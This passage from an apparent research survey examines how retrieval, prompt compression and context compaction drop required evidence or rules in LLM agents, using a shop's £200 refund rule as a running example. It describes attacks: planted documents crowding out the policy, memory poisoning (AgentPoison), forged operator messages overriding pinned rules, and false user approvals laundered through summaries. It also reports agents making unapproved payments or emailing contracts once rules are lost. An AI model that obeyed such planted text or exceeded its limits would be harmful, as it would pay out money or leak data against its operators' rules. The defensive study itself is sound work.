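A hub shows up in many searches, so a defender can look for it without judging its wording. The tool in *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) scans a store for items that appear in an unusually large share of results, then removes them or lowers their rank. It looks for both hubs that dominate nearly every search and hubs for a single subject. *When Global Gating Is Enough* (2026) instead checks each document before it enters the store, by comparing it with a fixed set of sample requests. The researchers assume an attacker who knows the defence and targets requests that are not in the sample.

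These checks are poorly suited to catching the supplier's three documents, which match only requests about coffee machine refunds. *When Global Gating Is Enough* explicitly excludes attacks on a single request. The shop's returns policy should match every request about returns, so a strict check for hubs on one subject could demote the document the assistant needs. Checks that cluster similar documents or take a vote across documents to choose an answer have a better chance against a group like the supplier's.

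Agents that search stored memories by similarity also retrieve only a limited number of them. Tran and colleagues describe AgentPoison, which optimises planted records so that a search returns them when a request contains a certain trigger, without affecting other requests. The attack is designed to get a harmful record retrieved, and pushing out useful memories is a possible side effect. Tran and colleagues sort attacks by whether they damage accuracy, privacy or fairness, and Mu and colleagues use five classes, but neither survey has a class for displaced evidence.

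### Crowding without an attacker

Evidence can be pushed out of search results even when nobody is trying to remove it. If the shop keeps its returns policies from the past six years, five outdated versions could outrank the current one. Zhou, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in company reports in *Financial Evidence Crowding*. In these reports, passages about the right company and measure often cover the wrong year or the wrong part of the business.

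The first experiment tested whether conflicting passages do more harm than other irrelevant ones. For each of 400 questions, the correct evidence was mixed with 30 irrelevant passages, which contradicted a detail of the question, such as the year, in one version but not in the other. The two sets of passages had almost the same average similarity to the question, yet the evidence reached the top ten 88.3% of the time among the compatible passages and 73.6% among the conflicting ones. Since the averages were nearly equal, more of the conflicting passages must have scored at the very top, where they competed with the evidence.

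Much of this loss is reversible because the evidence is still among the candidates. Zhou and colleagues trained a correction that adjusts each passage's score according to whether its company, period and other details fit the question. Reordering the same candidates this way raised Recall@10 (here, the share of questions whose evidence reaches the top ten) from 0.757 to 0.902.

Those candidate sets were artificial, so the researchers also searched an ordinary index with 571 questions. The evidence was in the top ten for 240 questions, between ranks 11 and 100 for 184, and outside the top 100 for 147. To find out how many of the 184 failures were due to crowding, they deleted every conflicting passage and checked whether the evidence moved into the top ten. It did in 80 cases, or 43.5%. Deleting enough passages of any kind would also move the evidence up. The test therefore shows that conflicting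 passages took up places in the top ten, but not that they ranked high because they conflicted.

Reordering the results for every question raised Recall@10 from 0.420 to 0.506 but made the order worse for 10.7% of questions. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a switch that applies the correction only when it is likely to help. With the switch, Recall@10 was 0.492, and only 2.6% of questions got a worse order. The switch repaired 53 of the 80 crowded cases. It needs some labelled examples from each new subject area, and the researchers used 50.

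Better ordering also led to better answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, when only the order of the evidence changed.

| | Original order | Corrected order |
|---|---|---|
| FinanceBench, 120 questions: correct answers | 61.7% | 70.8% |
| FinanceBench: answers with unsupported claims | 18.3% | 10.0% |
| FinQA, 1,047 questions: correct answers | 67.4% | 70.4% |
| FinQA: answers with unsupported claims | 16.1% | 13.9% |

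The gain on FinanceBench is 11 questions, but the larger FinQA set also shows a gain. This is good evidence that search order affects answers even when no document is malicious. It doesn't isolate the effect of starvation, because moving the right passage into the top ten also moves a wrong one out, and the model may have improved because it no longer read figures for the wrong year. The correction can also move evidence already in the top ten closer to the front, where a model may use it better.

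This kind of correction could help the shop with old policies, since a date is easy to check. It would help less against the supplier's documents, which are current and on the right subject and differ only in describing the supplier's terms instead of the shop's. The application would need a way to select the shop's own policy for questions about the shop's refunds. Reordering also can't recover evidence that the first search missed, as it did for 147 of the 571 questions. An attacker would find it harder to cause such a miss, because pushing a third-ranked policy out of the first 100 candidates takes 98 higher-scoring passages instead of three.

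## Tests that detect missing text

The supplier's three guides pushed the returns policy to sixth place, and the search returned only five documents, so the assistant did not receive the policy. If the search had returned eight, the assistant would have received both the policy and the same three guides. A detector that scores only the guides gives them the same score in both cases, so it is wrong in one.

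### The same text under different budgets

A prompt compressor creates the same problem. The supplier's reworded email crowded the manager's £200 rule out of a 50-token budget, but with 70 tokens the compressor would keep the whole rule. Similarly, 70,000 tokens of correspondence can trigger compaction before the assistant decides on a refund if the threshold is 150,000 tokens, but not if it is 900,000.

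Let x be the untrusted passage, B the budget and T the rest of the text. Whether x causes a loss depends on all three, but a content-based detector computes its score D(x) from x alone. Suppose x causes a loss in a fraction p of the cases where it appears. D(x) is the same in every case, so any threshold either always blocks x, which is wrong in a fraction 1 − p of cases, or always passes it, which is wrong in a fraction p. The detector's error rate on x is therefore at least the smaller of p and 1 − p, or 30% if p is 0.3.

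Fixing the budget doesn't solve this, because T still varies. The email that makes the compressor delete the manager's rule in one conversation does no harm in a conversation without such a rule. A developer could also give the detector the budget and the rest of the prompt, but the detector would then be predicting what the compressor will delete, which the application can find out by running the compressor.

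### Traces of known attacks

The best reply to this argument is that a detector can learn to recognise traces that attackers leave and honest writers don't, so it doesn't need to predict the loss. Blocking a document written to manipulate the search is reasonable even if it would have displaced nothing.

*CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives good evidence for this. It tested three attacks that plant false answers in a document store and copy the user's question into the planted documents so that the search finds them. A simple filter removed any retrieved document with a passage that closely resembled the question. The attacks then succeeded less than 12% of the time on every model and question set. Without an attack, the filter lowered accuracy by at most 0.8 points on two question sets and by about 3 points on the third. When the attackers paraphrased the question instead,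 using a language model to look for paraphrases kept the attacks' success rate between 6% and 8%.

However, the trace helps detection only if attackers leave it. Jung and colleagues also built an attack that doesn't copy the question, and it succeeded 75% of the time against the first filter and 73% against the second. Its documents had an average GPT-2 perplexity of about 400, so a perplexity filter might catch many of them, but an attacker could try to lower their perplexity.

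Learned traces are therefore worth using against attacks that somebody has already collected, especially when the attack can't work without the trace. They don't help when an honest supplier's delivery list crowds out the £200 rule.

### Checking for loss instead of intent

An honest supplier and an attacker could send the same delivery list, so analyzing the list cannot reveal which one sent it. Loss is easier to detect because the application can compare the text that entered the lossy step with the text that came out.

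A lossy step is supposed to delete some text, so the comparison helps only if somebody knows which text matters. This is fairly easy to know for a rule that the manager typed into the conversation. It is harder for a search, because nobody has listed the documents that each request needs.

The table lists five tests that use information beyond the suspicious passage. The case for three of them rests mainly on reasoning about how the attacks work, not on measured detection rates.

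| Test | What it needs | Extra cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for required items in the output | A list of those items | A text search or a call to a judge model | Measured |
| Plant a test fact and look for it | Control over the input | A few tokens and a text search | Reasoning |
| Run the step with and without an untrusted source | A record of where each passage came from | One more run per source | Reasoning |
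| Compare results from full and shortened text | The full text | Up to one full-length run | Measured, without an attacker |
| Repeat the search with a larger k | Access to the search | A second search and often a second answer | Reasoning |

### Survival checks

A survival check looks for each required item in the output of a lossy step. It detects a missing item whatever caused the loss, but only if someone listed that item as required.

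The simplest version searches for exact words. It takes almost no compute, and instructions hidden in the text can't influence it, but it misjudges paraphrases. A search for "£200" would reject a summary that preserves the rule by saying the manager approves refunds over two hundred pounds, and it would accept one that says the £200 limit no longer applies.

A language model acting as judge can handle both cases. Salle and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 only a summary and a list of instructions that people had confirmed were still in force. The judge had to explain its reasoning before marking each instruction as preserved, dropped or contradicted. It counted a reworded instruction as preserved if an agent could still recover its substance from the summary. It marked only 3 of the roughly 50 lost instructions as contradicted, so most losses were omissions, the kind a survival check finds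 best.

Judges still make mistakes. Chen compared three judges, and any two of them agreed on only 62% to 83% of the summaries, partly because one always reported the rule as lost. An operator should test a judge on summaries that people have already labelled.

Exact matching works better for names that an agent must reproduce precisely, such as the name of its refund tool. *Control Under Compression* tests this with CompressAgent, a benchmark for shortening agents' standing instructions. It has nine sets of instructions, including one on when to escalate a refund. The researchers used the compressor LLMLingua to shorten each set to about 50%, 25% and 10% of its length. None of the 27 shortened sets contained every required name. Agents completed 10% of their tasks with the 50% versions and none with the shorter ones, so a text search for the names would have given a useful warning before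 any agent ran.

An even earlier check compares the length of the required text with the budget. If the £200 rule takes 20 tokens and the tool description it depends on takes 45, a budget of 50 can't hold both in their original wording. One compressor in CompressAgent makes this calculation automatically. It extracts the rules, marks the mandatory ones, and adds up the length of those rules and anything they depend on.

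| Share of the instructions kept | Tasks completed when the mandatory rules fit | Tasks completed when they did not fit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85.3% | 31.6% |
| 35% | 52.7% | 35.0% |
| 25% | 26.7% | 20.5% |

The warning is informative at 50% but much less so at 25%, where most agents fail even without a warning. The program may miss a rule during extraction, or may shorten the wording too much for the agent to follow. Agents can also disobey rules that are kept, as Wang and colleagues found in long conversations.

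### When most of the alarms are right

Chen's sessions show what would happen if a survival check blocked every summary that failed. The judge found the rule missing from 315 of 405 summaries, so the check would have fired on

315/405 ≈ 78%

of them. Agents broke the rule in 38% of those 315 sessions, or about 120. Blocking would have prevented the 120 violations, but it would also have stopped 195 sessions in which the agent did nothing wrong.

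The ratio would be much worse in the shop, because all of Chen's sessions ended with a request that would break the rule. Suppose the assistant compacts 1,000 conversations in a month, and 20 of them involve a refund above £200. At Chen's rates, the check would fire on 778 conversations. About 16 of those would involve a large refund, and in about 6 of the 16 the assistant would pay without approval. An operator who blocked every flagged conversation would interrupt 778 customers to prevent about 6 unapproved refunds.

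The operator should respond to these alarms by copying the missing rule from the original conversation back into the summary. Raising a threshold wouldn't help, because the alarms are correct. At 20 tokens each, 778 repairs add 15,560 tokens a month, less than the text of one long conversation. Repair also makes the judge's false alarms nearly harmless, because they only make the rule appear twice. A missed loss is still harmful, so the operator should tell the judge to report an item as missing when in doubt.

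The 78% is not a normal rate, since it includes sessions with attacks and Chen deliberately kept the summaries short. With summaries of up to 300 words, only 12% lost the rule. But the alarm rate also rises with the number of required items. If each of r items survives with probability s, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is missing is

1 − sʳ.

Salle and colleagues measured an 81% survival rate. At that rate, a list of ten instructions would set off the check on 1 − 0.81¹⁰ ≈ 88% of summaries if each instruction were lost independently. Real losses tend to occur together, which would lower this figure, but an operator with a long list should still expect alarms on most summaries.

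Alarms this frequent are very weak evidence of an attack. To detect one, the operator would need to know how much more text is missing than usual, which is the idea behind adversarial information loss.

### Planted facts

An application can also plant a harmless test fact in its trusted text and look for it after the lossy step. If a crowded budget or a cut-off removes that whole part of the prompt, the test fact disappears too. Its absence can reveal the loss even when nobody has listed the rules that matter.

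The test fact has to resemble the text it stands for. A random code is a poor choice for a compressor that keeps surprising tokens, because the code would survive even if the compressor dropped the word "not" from a rule. It is also a poor choice for a summariser, which might reasonably drop a code unrelated to the task. An invented rule similar in length and wording to the real ones would be a better test. Even then, an attacker who targets the £200 rule could remove it and leave the test rule in place.

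Planting a test fact can also cause the loss it is meant to detect. In the example with the supplier's original email, the email's 30 high-scoring tokens and the rule's 20 exactly filled the budget of 50. Adding an 8-token test fact that scored higher than the rule would push out 8 of the rule's tokens. The operator should therefore run this test on a copy of the prompt, or on sample conversations before the application goes live.

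### Removing one source at a time

An operator can test whether the supplier's email caused the loss by running the compressor with and without it. The compressor keeps all 20 tokens of the rule when the email is absent and none when the reworded version is included. The operator then knows which source to shorten or move to a separate budget, which they couldn't learn from a survival check alone.

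The test identifies which text pushed out the rule but not whether anyone intended it, so it also flags the legitimate delivery list. It can also miss the cause when two sources are each enough to push out the rule. Suppose two emails each contain 50 tokens that outrank the rule. If either one is removed, the other still fills the budget, so the rule is missing in both runs and neither email appears responsible. Removing all untrusted text at once reveals the problem in one extra run, but doesn't show which email to act on. Testing every combination of m sources would take 2ᵐ runs.

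Random variation is another difficulty when a language model writes the summary. If the summary keeps the rule half the time regardless of the email, then in 25% of comparisons the rule will, by chance, appear in the summary written without the email and be missing from the one written with it. Running each version several times would reduce this error but require more calls to the model.

The application should compare the required text in the two outputs, not the assistant's final answers, because those can differ even without an attack. For example, if the supplier's email contains the date the customer returned the machine, removing the email should change the answer.

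### Full text against shortened text

Comparing results from the full and shortened text can reveal losses that nobody anticipated. CompressAgent does this before deployment, with 225 tasks and three Qwen models. A program checks whether the agent reached the required final state without breaking the rules. Agents given the full instructions completed 93.8% of the tasks. The table shows three ways of shortening the instructions.

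| Share of the instructions kept | A model rewrites the text | A program keeps whole sections | A program keeps extracted rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 92.7% | 92.4% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 37.8% | 67.9% | 49.5% |
| 35% | 19.9% | 47.0% | 39.0% |
| 25% | 16.7% | 20.4% | 21.2% |

The benchmark has no attacker, so this damage is ordinary loss. Rewriting the instructions caused almost no loss at the 75% budget but made agents fail most tasks at 50%, so a good result at one budget doesn't show that a smaller one is safe. Length alone is also a poor guide to the damage. At the 35% budget, rewriting and keeping whole sections both left about 503 tokens, but the agents completed more than twice as many tasks with whole sections.

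The ranking of the methods is less certain because there are only nine sets of instructions and results varied widely between them. At 35%, keeping extracted rules beat rewriting by 84 points on one set and lost by 23 on another. The average difference was 19 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.6 to 41. A shop would have to compare the methods on its own instructions to find out which works better for it.

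Most of the failures in CompressAgent were easy to notice. Of 9,992 failed runs, all but 21 ended in a failed tool call or in output that the program couldn't parse. But an agent that loses a prohibition may run without any error, as in Chen's office example, where the agent emailed the contract to the outside lawyer.

The comparison is expensive on live requests because it requires the full-length run that compression was meant to avoid. Rewriting the instructions to 75% of their length lowered the cost per run by 19%, so repeating more than 19% of requests at full length would cost more than the compression saved. An operator could repeat a small random sample, which would reveal frequent losses but probably miss an attack on a single customer's case.

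Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Slipstream*, found a way to check summaries with less computation. When a conversation triggers compaction, the agent keeps working on the full text while another model call writes the summary. By the time the summary is ready, the agent has usually taken two to four more steps. A judge then checks whether the summary contains the facts those steps used and supports the same plan. If it doesn't, the system repairs the summary using the judge's diagnosis.

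The timing matters because an agent that has already switched to the summary can't reveal what is missing. In one of their examples, the agent was checking three possible answers to a question, and the summary dropped Tom, the correct one. An agent working from that summary would reasonably check the other two, while an agent with the full text would continue checking Tom, which exposes the omission. About 90% of the failures they found were omissions, which fits with Salle and colleagues finding few contradictions.

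Slipstream raised the share of tasks completed by 2.6 to 8.8 percentage points on programming and 1.3 to 4.6 points on web research, compared with ordinary compaction. Running the summariser in parallel without the judge brought no clear gain in accuracy, so the improvement came from the judge. Judges of 2 and 3 billion parameters still gave gains of 4.8 to 9.8 points on programming tasks with a 9-billion-parameter agent, so the judge doesn't have to be large.

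The judge rejected only 5.4% to 8.5% of summaries on programming tasks and 1.0% to 3.5% on web research, far below the 78% alarm rate from Chen's sessions. One reason is that it checks only for what the next few steps need. These low rates can still matter over a long task. If an agent compacts five times and the judge rejects 7% of summaries, about 30% of tasks will have at least one rejection.

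The system also finished the whole task 11% to 40% sooner because the agent no longer waited for each summary. However, the agent needs spare room in its context to keep working, so compaction has to start before the conversation reaches the model's limit.

Slipstream is much less suited to detecting the loss of the £200 refund limit. On web research, 97% of compaction errors first showed up in the agent's next step, and on programming, 88% showed up within three steps. But those errors involved information the agent was using. If the assistant spends its next three steps reading correspondence, nothing it does depends on the refund limit. A summary without the limit would then pass unless the assistant happened to mention the limit in its written reasoning. Chen and colleagues also did not test Slipstream against an attacker. If a planted command misled the agent when it was working from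 the full text, its next steps would be a bad standard for judging the summary.

### A wider search

The equivalent test for a search is to repeat it with a larger k. In the shop's example, raising k from five to eight brings back the returns policy. If the assistant's answer changes, the operator knows that a document just below the cut-off mattered. The second search takes little compute, but comparing answers requires running the main model again on more text.

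If the operator knows that every refund request needs the policy, the application can check the policy's rank without generating a second answer. It can also repeat the search without the supplier's documents. The policy then returns to third place, which shows that those documents displaced it.

A larger k makes displacement harder but doesn't prevent it, since an attacker can add more documents. The test also can't find a policy that the search ranks far down for ordinary reasons. The answer may change just because the extra documents are distracting, so a difference is a reason to look at the documents, not proof of an attack.

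### Clusters of similar documents

Some detectors examine all the retrieved documents together and look for a group that are unusually similar to each other. There is reason to expect such groups, because Jung and colleagues prove that documents close to a request must also be fairly close to each other.

Let x₁ to xₙ be the documents' vectors, q the request's vector and c the centroid, which is the average of the document vectors. Each difference xⱼ − q equals (xⱼ − c) + (c − q). Its squared length is therefore

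|xⱼ − q|² = |xⱼ − c|² + |c − q|² + 2(xⱼ − c) · (c − q).

Averaging over the documents removes the last term, because the differences from an average always sum to zero. That leaves

(1/n) Σ |xⱼ − q|² = (1/n) Σ |xⱼ − c|² + |c − q|².

The documents' spread around their centroid can't exceed their mean squared distance to the request, because |c − q|² can't be negative. For example, if the request is at (0, 0) and two documents are at (3, 1) and (3, −1), the centroid is (3, 0). The mean squared distance to the request is 10, the spread is 1, and the squared distance from the centroid to the request is 9.

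An attacker who places several documents very close to the request therefore also places them close to each other, and a cluster detector may flag them. But honest documents that are very close to the request are also close to each other. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance to the request is 2 − 2 × similarity. The supplier's three guides have an average similarity of 0.893, so their spread is at most 0.21. The customer's email, the order record and the returns policy average 0.837, so their spread is at most 0.33. Because these are upper limits, the honest documents could still form the tighter group.

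The attacker also doesn't need to get as close as possible. Documents that only just beat the policy's similarity of 0.81 have a limit of 0.38, looser than the limit for honest documents. TrustRAG, a published defence, removes tight clusters. Jung and colleagues found that making the planted documents less alike raised their attack's success rate against it from 11.5% to 28.7%.

TrustRAG can also remove the evidence when there is no attack. Jung and colleagues tested this on NeoQA, a set of questions about invented news events, so the model couldn't know the answers from training. TrustRAG removed 91% of the retrieved documents, and accuracy fell from 29.1% to 5.8%, slightly above the 3.3% that the model scored with no documents. Across ten threshold settings, accuracy never exceeded 12.6%.

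On HotpotQA, an older set of questions based on Wikipedia, TrustRAG removed only 13% of the documents, and accuracy fell from 49.1% to 43.7%. The model could answer 37.2% of those questions without any documents, so the fall in accuracy understates the damage. A shop's returns policy is more like the invented news, because the main model can learn it only from the documents. Before using a cluster detector, an operator should therefore measure how much honest evidence it removes, and test it on facts that the model doesn't already know.

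### Voting when the evidence is missing

Voting compares the documents' claims instead of measuring their similarity. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) has the main model answer the question from each document separately. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system then gives the main model only the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, preferring higher-ranked documents in a tie.

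If the contradiction checker made no mistakes and malicious documents were in the minority, this method would select exactly the honest documents. The honest documents agree, so they form a consistent set containing more than half of the total. Any consistent set with a malicious document has to exclude every honest one, which makes it smaller. Simulations by Shen and colleagues suggest that, with a realistic error rate, the method tolerates about three malicious documents in ten.

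Their main tests replaced one of ten retrieved documents with a command to give a false answer. The table shows accuracy on 100 questions about recent news.

| | No attack | First document replaced | Tenth document replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ordinary search | 64% | 49% | 12% |
| Mistral-7B, with voting | 70% | 68% | 60% |
| GPT-4o-mini, ordinary search | 77% | 49% | 64% |
| GPT-4o-mini, with voting | 76% | 70% | 76% |

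Voting removed most of the harm and lowered accuracy little or not at all when there was no attack. It adds one short answer per document, which raised the median time per question with Mistral-7B from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds. In a harder test with four of ten documents replaced, accuracy with voting was about 52%, twice that of an earlier voting method.

These tests remove some evidence, because each false document replaces a real one. But in the test with four replacements, the researchers first made sure that every document contained the right answer, so six good copies remained. The results therefore show that voting can cope with losing some copies of the evidence, but they don't show that it can cope with losing the only copy.

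Only 19% to 31% of the documents in the original search results contained the correct answer, depending on the question set. The system drops any document from which the model answers "I don't know", so few votes for the correct answer may be left. If three of ten documents contain the correct answer, three false documents that give the same wrong answer are enough to force a tie.

Jung and colleagues tested what happens when attackers can win the vote. They added ten documents per question, and the search returned five. Against two other voting defences, their attack and an older one produced the attacker's chosen answer 53% to 59% of the time on HotpotQA with a Llama model.

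In the shop, the five retrieved documents are the supplier's three guides, the customer's email and the order record. Suppose the guides say that customers can return machines within 30 days, while the shop's own policy, which is missing from the results, allows only 14. The email and the order record don't answer the question, so the system drops them, and the vote is three to none for 30 days. Raising k to eight retrieves the policy, but the vote is still three to one for 30 days, so the system discards the policy's answer.

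Voting can reveal missing evidence when the model answers "I don't know" from every document. The application can then tell the support worker that it found no relevant policy. The supplier's guides prevent this by answering a closely related question.

Giving documents different weights could help. Shen and colleagues suggest that a company could weight documents by the author's seniority or the date of the last update, and that the system could choose the consistent set with the greatest total weight. They did not test this. If the shop's policy had a weight of five and each of the three guides had a weight of one, the system would choose the policy by five to three, provided the search had returned it.

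## Designs that keep required text from being dropped

If a survival check finds that a summary has dropped the manager's £200 rule, the application can copy the rule back in. It can also keep the rule out of the text it summarises, or enforce the rule in a way that doesn't depend on the text the model reads.

### Pinning

Pinning exempts required text from a lossy step and restores it word for word afterwards. In Chen's version for compaction, the application copies each rule from the conversation into a separate store. When the conversation grows too long, a model summarises it. After every compaction, the application adds the stored rules to the summary in their original wording and checks that the new context contains them, so the wording can't drift from one summary to the next.

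Chen tested pinning on the same nine tasks and seven models. With pinning, agents broke the rule in none of 189 episodes, compared with 30% after ordinary compaction. They also never broke it in another 189 episodes with an attacker, though these used the fixed attacks, not the stronger commands that Chen later searched for. Stronger commands shouldn't matter much, because the pinned copy never passes through the summariser. The pinned text took about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token conversation.

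A prominent rule could make an agent refuse too much, so Chen also gave three models permitted versions of the tasks, such as a purchase below the spending limit. The agents completed 99% of them with pinning, compared with 90% when the rule was just part of the full conversation.

Chen compared pinning with two other defences on three models and the five organisation-specific rules.

| Episodes that broke the rule | Ordinary compaction | With a command aimed at the summariser |
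|---|---|---|
| No defence | 40% | 42% |
| Prompt that labels outside text as untrusted data | 43% | 45% |
| Rule in the system prompt | 0% | 0% |
| Pinning | 0% | 0% |

The label didn't help because it only marks which text in the context the model should distrust, and the harm came from a sentence that had been dropped. Putting rules in the system prompt worked as well as pinning them, but only for rules that a developer can put there.

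### Finding the rules to pin

An application can pin only written text, so it can't pin an unwritten understanding that regular customers get more lenient treatment. Someone or something also has to identify the rules to pin.

Wang and colleagues used a model with 9 billion parameters to read each user message and add any lasting instruction to a list, which the application appends to the summary. The list captured 90% to 95% of the instructions, depending on the kind of conversation, while the summaries alone had kept 1% to 12%. On questions with two possible answers, the main model then followed the instruction 93% to 96% of the time, compared with about 54% after ordinary compaction. Reading the user messages in a 100,000-token conversation took at most 13 seconds.

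Because the small model reads only user messages, a rule in the supplier's email never reaches the list. But the procedure only adds instructions, so if the manager raises her limit to £300, both limits stay on the list and the main model has to work out which one applies. The small model also missed 5% to 10% of the instructions. The shop would do better to let the manager herself pin a rule that controls payments.

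### Forged authority

Chen also tried to defeat pinning, with 60 episodes per test. Pinning the relevant rule among 15 others caused no violations. When the agent summarised a tool output containing a notice that the rule no longer applied, it violated the rule in 2% of episodes. With a recent message falsely presented as the operator's replacement for the pinned rules, the rate was 17%. When Chen added a statement to the pin that nothing in the conversation could override it, the rate was 10%, a difference of about four episodes that could easily be chance.

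The weakness, which Zhu's forged labels exploited, is that an attacker can write the same words as the operator. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) argues that any learned filter that separates commands from data by content alone has this weakness, because some text will always fool it. The argument doesn't establish how often this happens. Chen concludes that operators need a channel outside the text. The shop could let managers change a pinned rule only on a settings page that requires a login.

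### Separate budgets

In the earlier example, the supplier's reworded email filled a compressor's whole budget of 50 tokens and pushed out the 20-token rule. If the application reserves 20 tokens for trusted text, the compressor keeps the rule regardless of what the email contains, along with 30 of the email's 50 high-scoring tokens. The prompt gets no longer, but the model receives less of the outside text and may miss something it needs. In a conversation without any rule, the reserved tokens go unused unless the application releases them.

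*Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested this idea on 25 synthetic agent histories. Cutting off old text and keeping a rolling summary lost or distorted a rule in 7 of 10 trials with moderate overflow and in all 10 with severe overflow. Pinning and a separate quota for each source preserved the rules in all 25 histories. A quota per source also limits how much of the customer's email a supplier can displace. The tests measured which text survived but did not measure how a model then behaved.

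The rules can be too long for their budget. In 25 of 48 overload tests, ordinary pinning left out part of the active rules and called the model anyway. When Santos-Grueiro added a check that all the rules fit, the agent stopped in those 25 cases instead. Somebody then has to shorten the rules, enlarge the budget or finish the case by hand, which is reasonable for a large refund.

### Keeping the oldest messages

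A design that needs fewer resources keeps only the start and end of a conversation, which worked in Chen's tests because the rule always came first. Santos-Grueiro got much worse results by inserting a rule early in recorded customer-service conversations and increasing the pressure on the token budget. Keeping the start and end preserved the rule in 43% of cases when the other text would have filled half the budget, and in none when there was three times as much text as would fit. In the same framework, a rule in the system prompt survived at every level of pressure under a different method that cuts text to a token limit. The original recordings came nowhere near overflowing, so these figures don't measure how often rules disappear in practice, but they show that keeping the start and end can drop a rule that appears early. This design also uses tokens on the first messages whether or not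 they matter.

Losing a rule doesn't always lead to a violation. In 90 further runs with five models, Santos-Grueiro recorded no unsafe actions. But the rule was missing or damaged in only 20 of those runs, and finding no unsafe actions in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. The tool descriptions also hinted at the rules, and the final requests were neutral, whereas Chen's asked for something the rule prohibited.

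### Reserved places in a search

A search can reserve places for vetted sources in the same way. Suppose the shop sets aside one of its five places for its own policies. The returns policy then reaches the assistant no matter how many guides the supplier adds. The three guides and the customer's email take the other four places, so the order record drops out.

Whether the policy gets the reserved place also depends on which documents count as vetted. If all of the shop's own records qualify, the order record takes the place with a similarity of 0.84, and the policy, at 0.81, is still missing. Two reserved places would hold both, but then the customer's email drops out. Adding a sixth place keeps the email but makes the prompt longer. When a request has nothing to do with policy, a reserved place brings in an irrelevant document unless the application also sets a minimum score. The shop's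 outdated policies could still take the place of the current one.

There appears to be no published test of reserved places, so how much they reduce relevance is unknown. The closest figure is for a different defence in *RAGuard* (2026), which combines a search model trained to resist planted documents with further filtering. When planted documents made up 10% of the collection, the filtering lowered recall in the top five results only from 0.319 to 0.314.

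### Who wrote what

Pins, budgets and reserved places all depend on provenance, the record of who wrote each piece of text. The application has this record at first because it stores every message with a role such as user or tool. Summaries usually omit it, so a line from the supplier's email and a line from the manager can end up side by side in the same list.

Dabirsiaghi (2026), in *Compaction Laundering*, measured what an attacker can gain from this in nine open-source coding agents. The agents read content that falsely claimed the user had approved an action. Five of the agents turn the conversation into plain text before summarising it, so the roles become words that a document can imitate. Their summaries recorded the false approval as the user's own in 87% to 100% of runs. The other four keep each role in a separate field, and their summaries made this error in none of 60 runs.

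The agent doesn't always act on such a summary. Dabirsiaghi ran one of the five vulnerable agents from start to finish, and it carried out a harmless test command in 3 of 6 sessions with the false approval and in none of 5 without it.

For the shop, a false approval gets around pinning. The assistant would still read the exact rule that refunds above £200 need the manager's approval, but it would also read in the summary that she had given it.

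The first remedy is to keep roles in a separate field until the summary is finished. A developer who can't do that should neutralise imitations of the role labels in outside text, much as StruQ does with its reserved tokens. A warning in the summariser's prompt is a poor substitute. When Dabirsiaghi combined Gemini CLI's warning with plain-text roles, 46% to 62% of the false approvals still got through, depending on the model. Further rounds of compaction didn't remove them, so the application has to protect the first round.

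The application can also check what the summary attributes to the user against the user's real messages. Requiring an exact match rejected 72% to 100% of legitimate content, because good summaries paraphrase. Dabirsiaghi's better version tests whether a claim resembles outside text more closely than it resembles anything the user wrote. It caught 77% of the false approvals and wrongly relabelled 2% of legitimate claims. The legitimate claims came from only four sessions, and nobody had yet tried to evade the check.

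### Checks on actions

An out-of-band defence is a program outside the model that checks what the model tries to do. The shop's refund tool could refuse any amount above £200 unless the shop's database contains the manager's approval. Even if the assistant had lost the rule or believed a false approval, it couldn't pay the refund. For a rule this simple, such a check is safer than trying to preserve the sentence that states it. But somebody has to write the rule as code, using data that a program can read.

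*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares this with how developers stopped database attacks. They fixed the structure of a query before adding the user's input, rather than getting better at recognising malicious input.

Writing a policy by hand for every task would be slow, so some systems derive one from the user's request. In Progent, a language model lists the permitted tools and arguments, and a program checks each tool call against the list. CaMeL works out the steps from the user's request, tracks where each value came from, and checks the value before a tool uses it. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of the AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

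Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo with Qwen2.5-7B. They also wrote an attack intended to persuade the model that updates Progent's policy.

| | No defence | Progent | Progent, attack adapted to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| User tasks completed | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent stopped most attacks, but the agent completed far fewer tasks and needed about 15 times as many model calls. Completion fell from 47.5% to 20.8% on Slack tasks but was unaffected on banking tasks.

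The adapted attack is weak evidence of how well Progent would resist a determined attacker. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the attack's harmless-sounding wording also made the agent less likely to obey it. They tested one small model and one attack template, and in one of the three task areas no attack succeeded even without a defence. For comparison, they cite earlier work in which adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of twelve defences that act on the text or the model.

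### Permissions derived from a summary

The quality of a derived policy depends on the text it is derived from. Progent normally derives one policy per session, which is too rigid for a long conversation. Fei and colleagues tested sessions with two tasks, and agents completed the second task in 7 of 60 cases with a fixed policy and in 41 of 60 with a new policy for each request. But Progent treats the latest user message as the request, and after compaction that message is often the summary, so Progent derives the new policy from the summary.

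Fei and colleagues found that this removed almost all of the protection. After compaction, attacks that Progent had previously blocked succeeded in 31 of 100 cases, compared with 33 of 100 with no defence.

A summary can cause this even when it leaves out everything the attacker wrote. Fei and colleagues examined 410 banking policies derived from summaries that had dropped the attacker's account number. Of these, 78 still allowed the attacker's transfer because they permitted a payment without fixing the recipient. The agent completed the attacker's call in 26 of 80 episodes where the policy allowed it, each time after rereading the planted text, and never when the policy refused it. In the shop, the program could end up enforcing a permission to refund anybody if the summary omits the customer's name, or to refund any amount if it omits the £200 rule.

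Keeping the outsider's text is no safer if it looks like ordinary data. In another test, the user gave the landlord's account, and a planted notice then stated a different one as fact. When the user later asked to pay the rent, policies derived from the summary allowed payment to the false account in 91% of cases with one policy-writing model and 59% with another. Policies derived from the user's own words never allowed that payment. Newer summarisers flagged nearly every planted command but missed most planted data.

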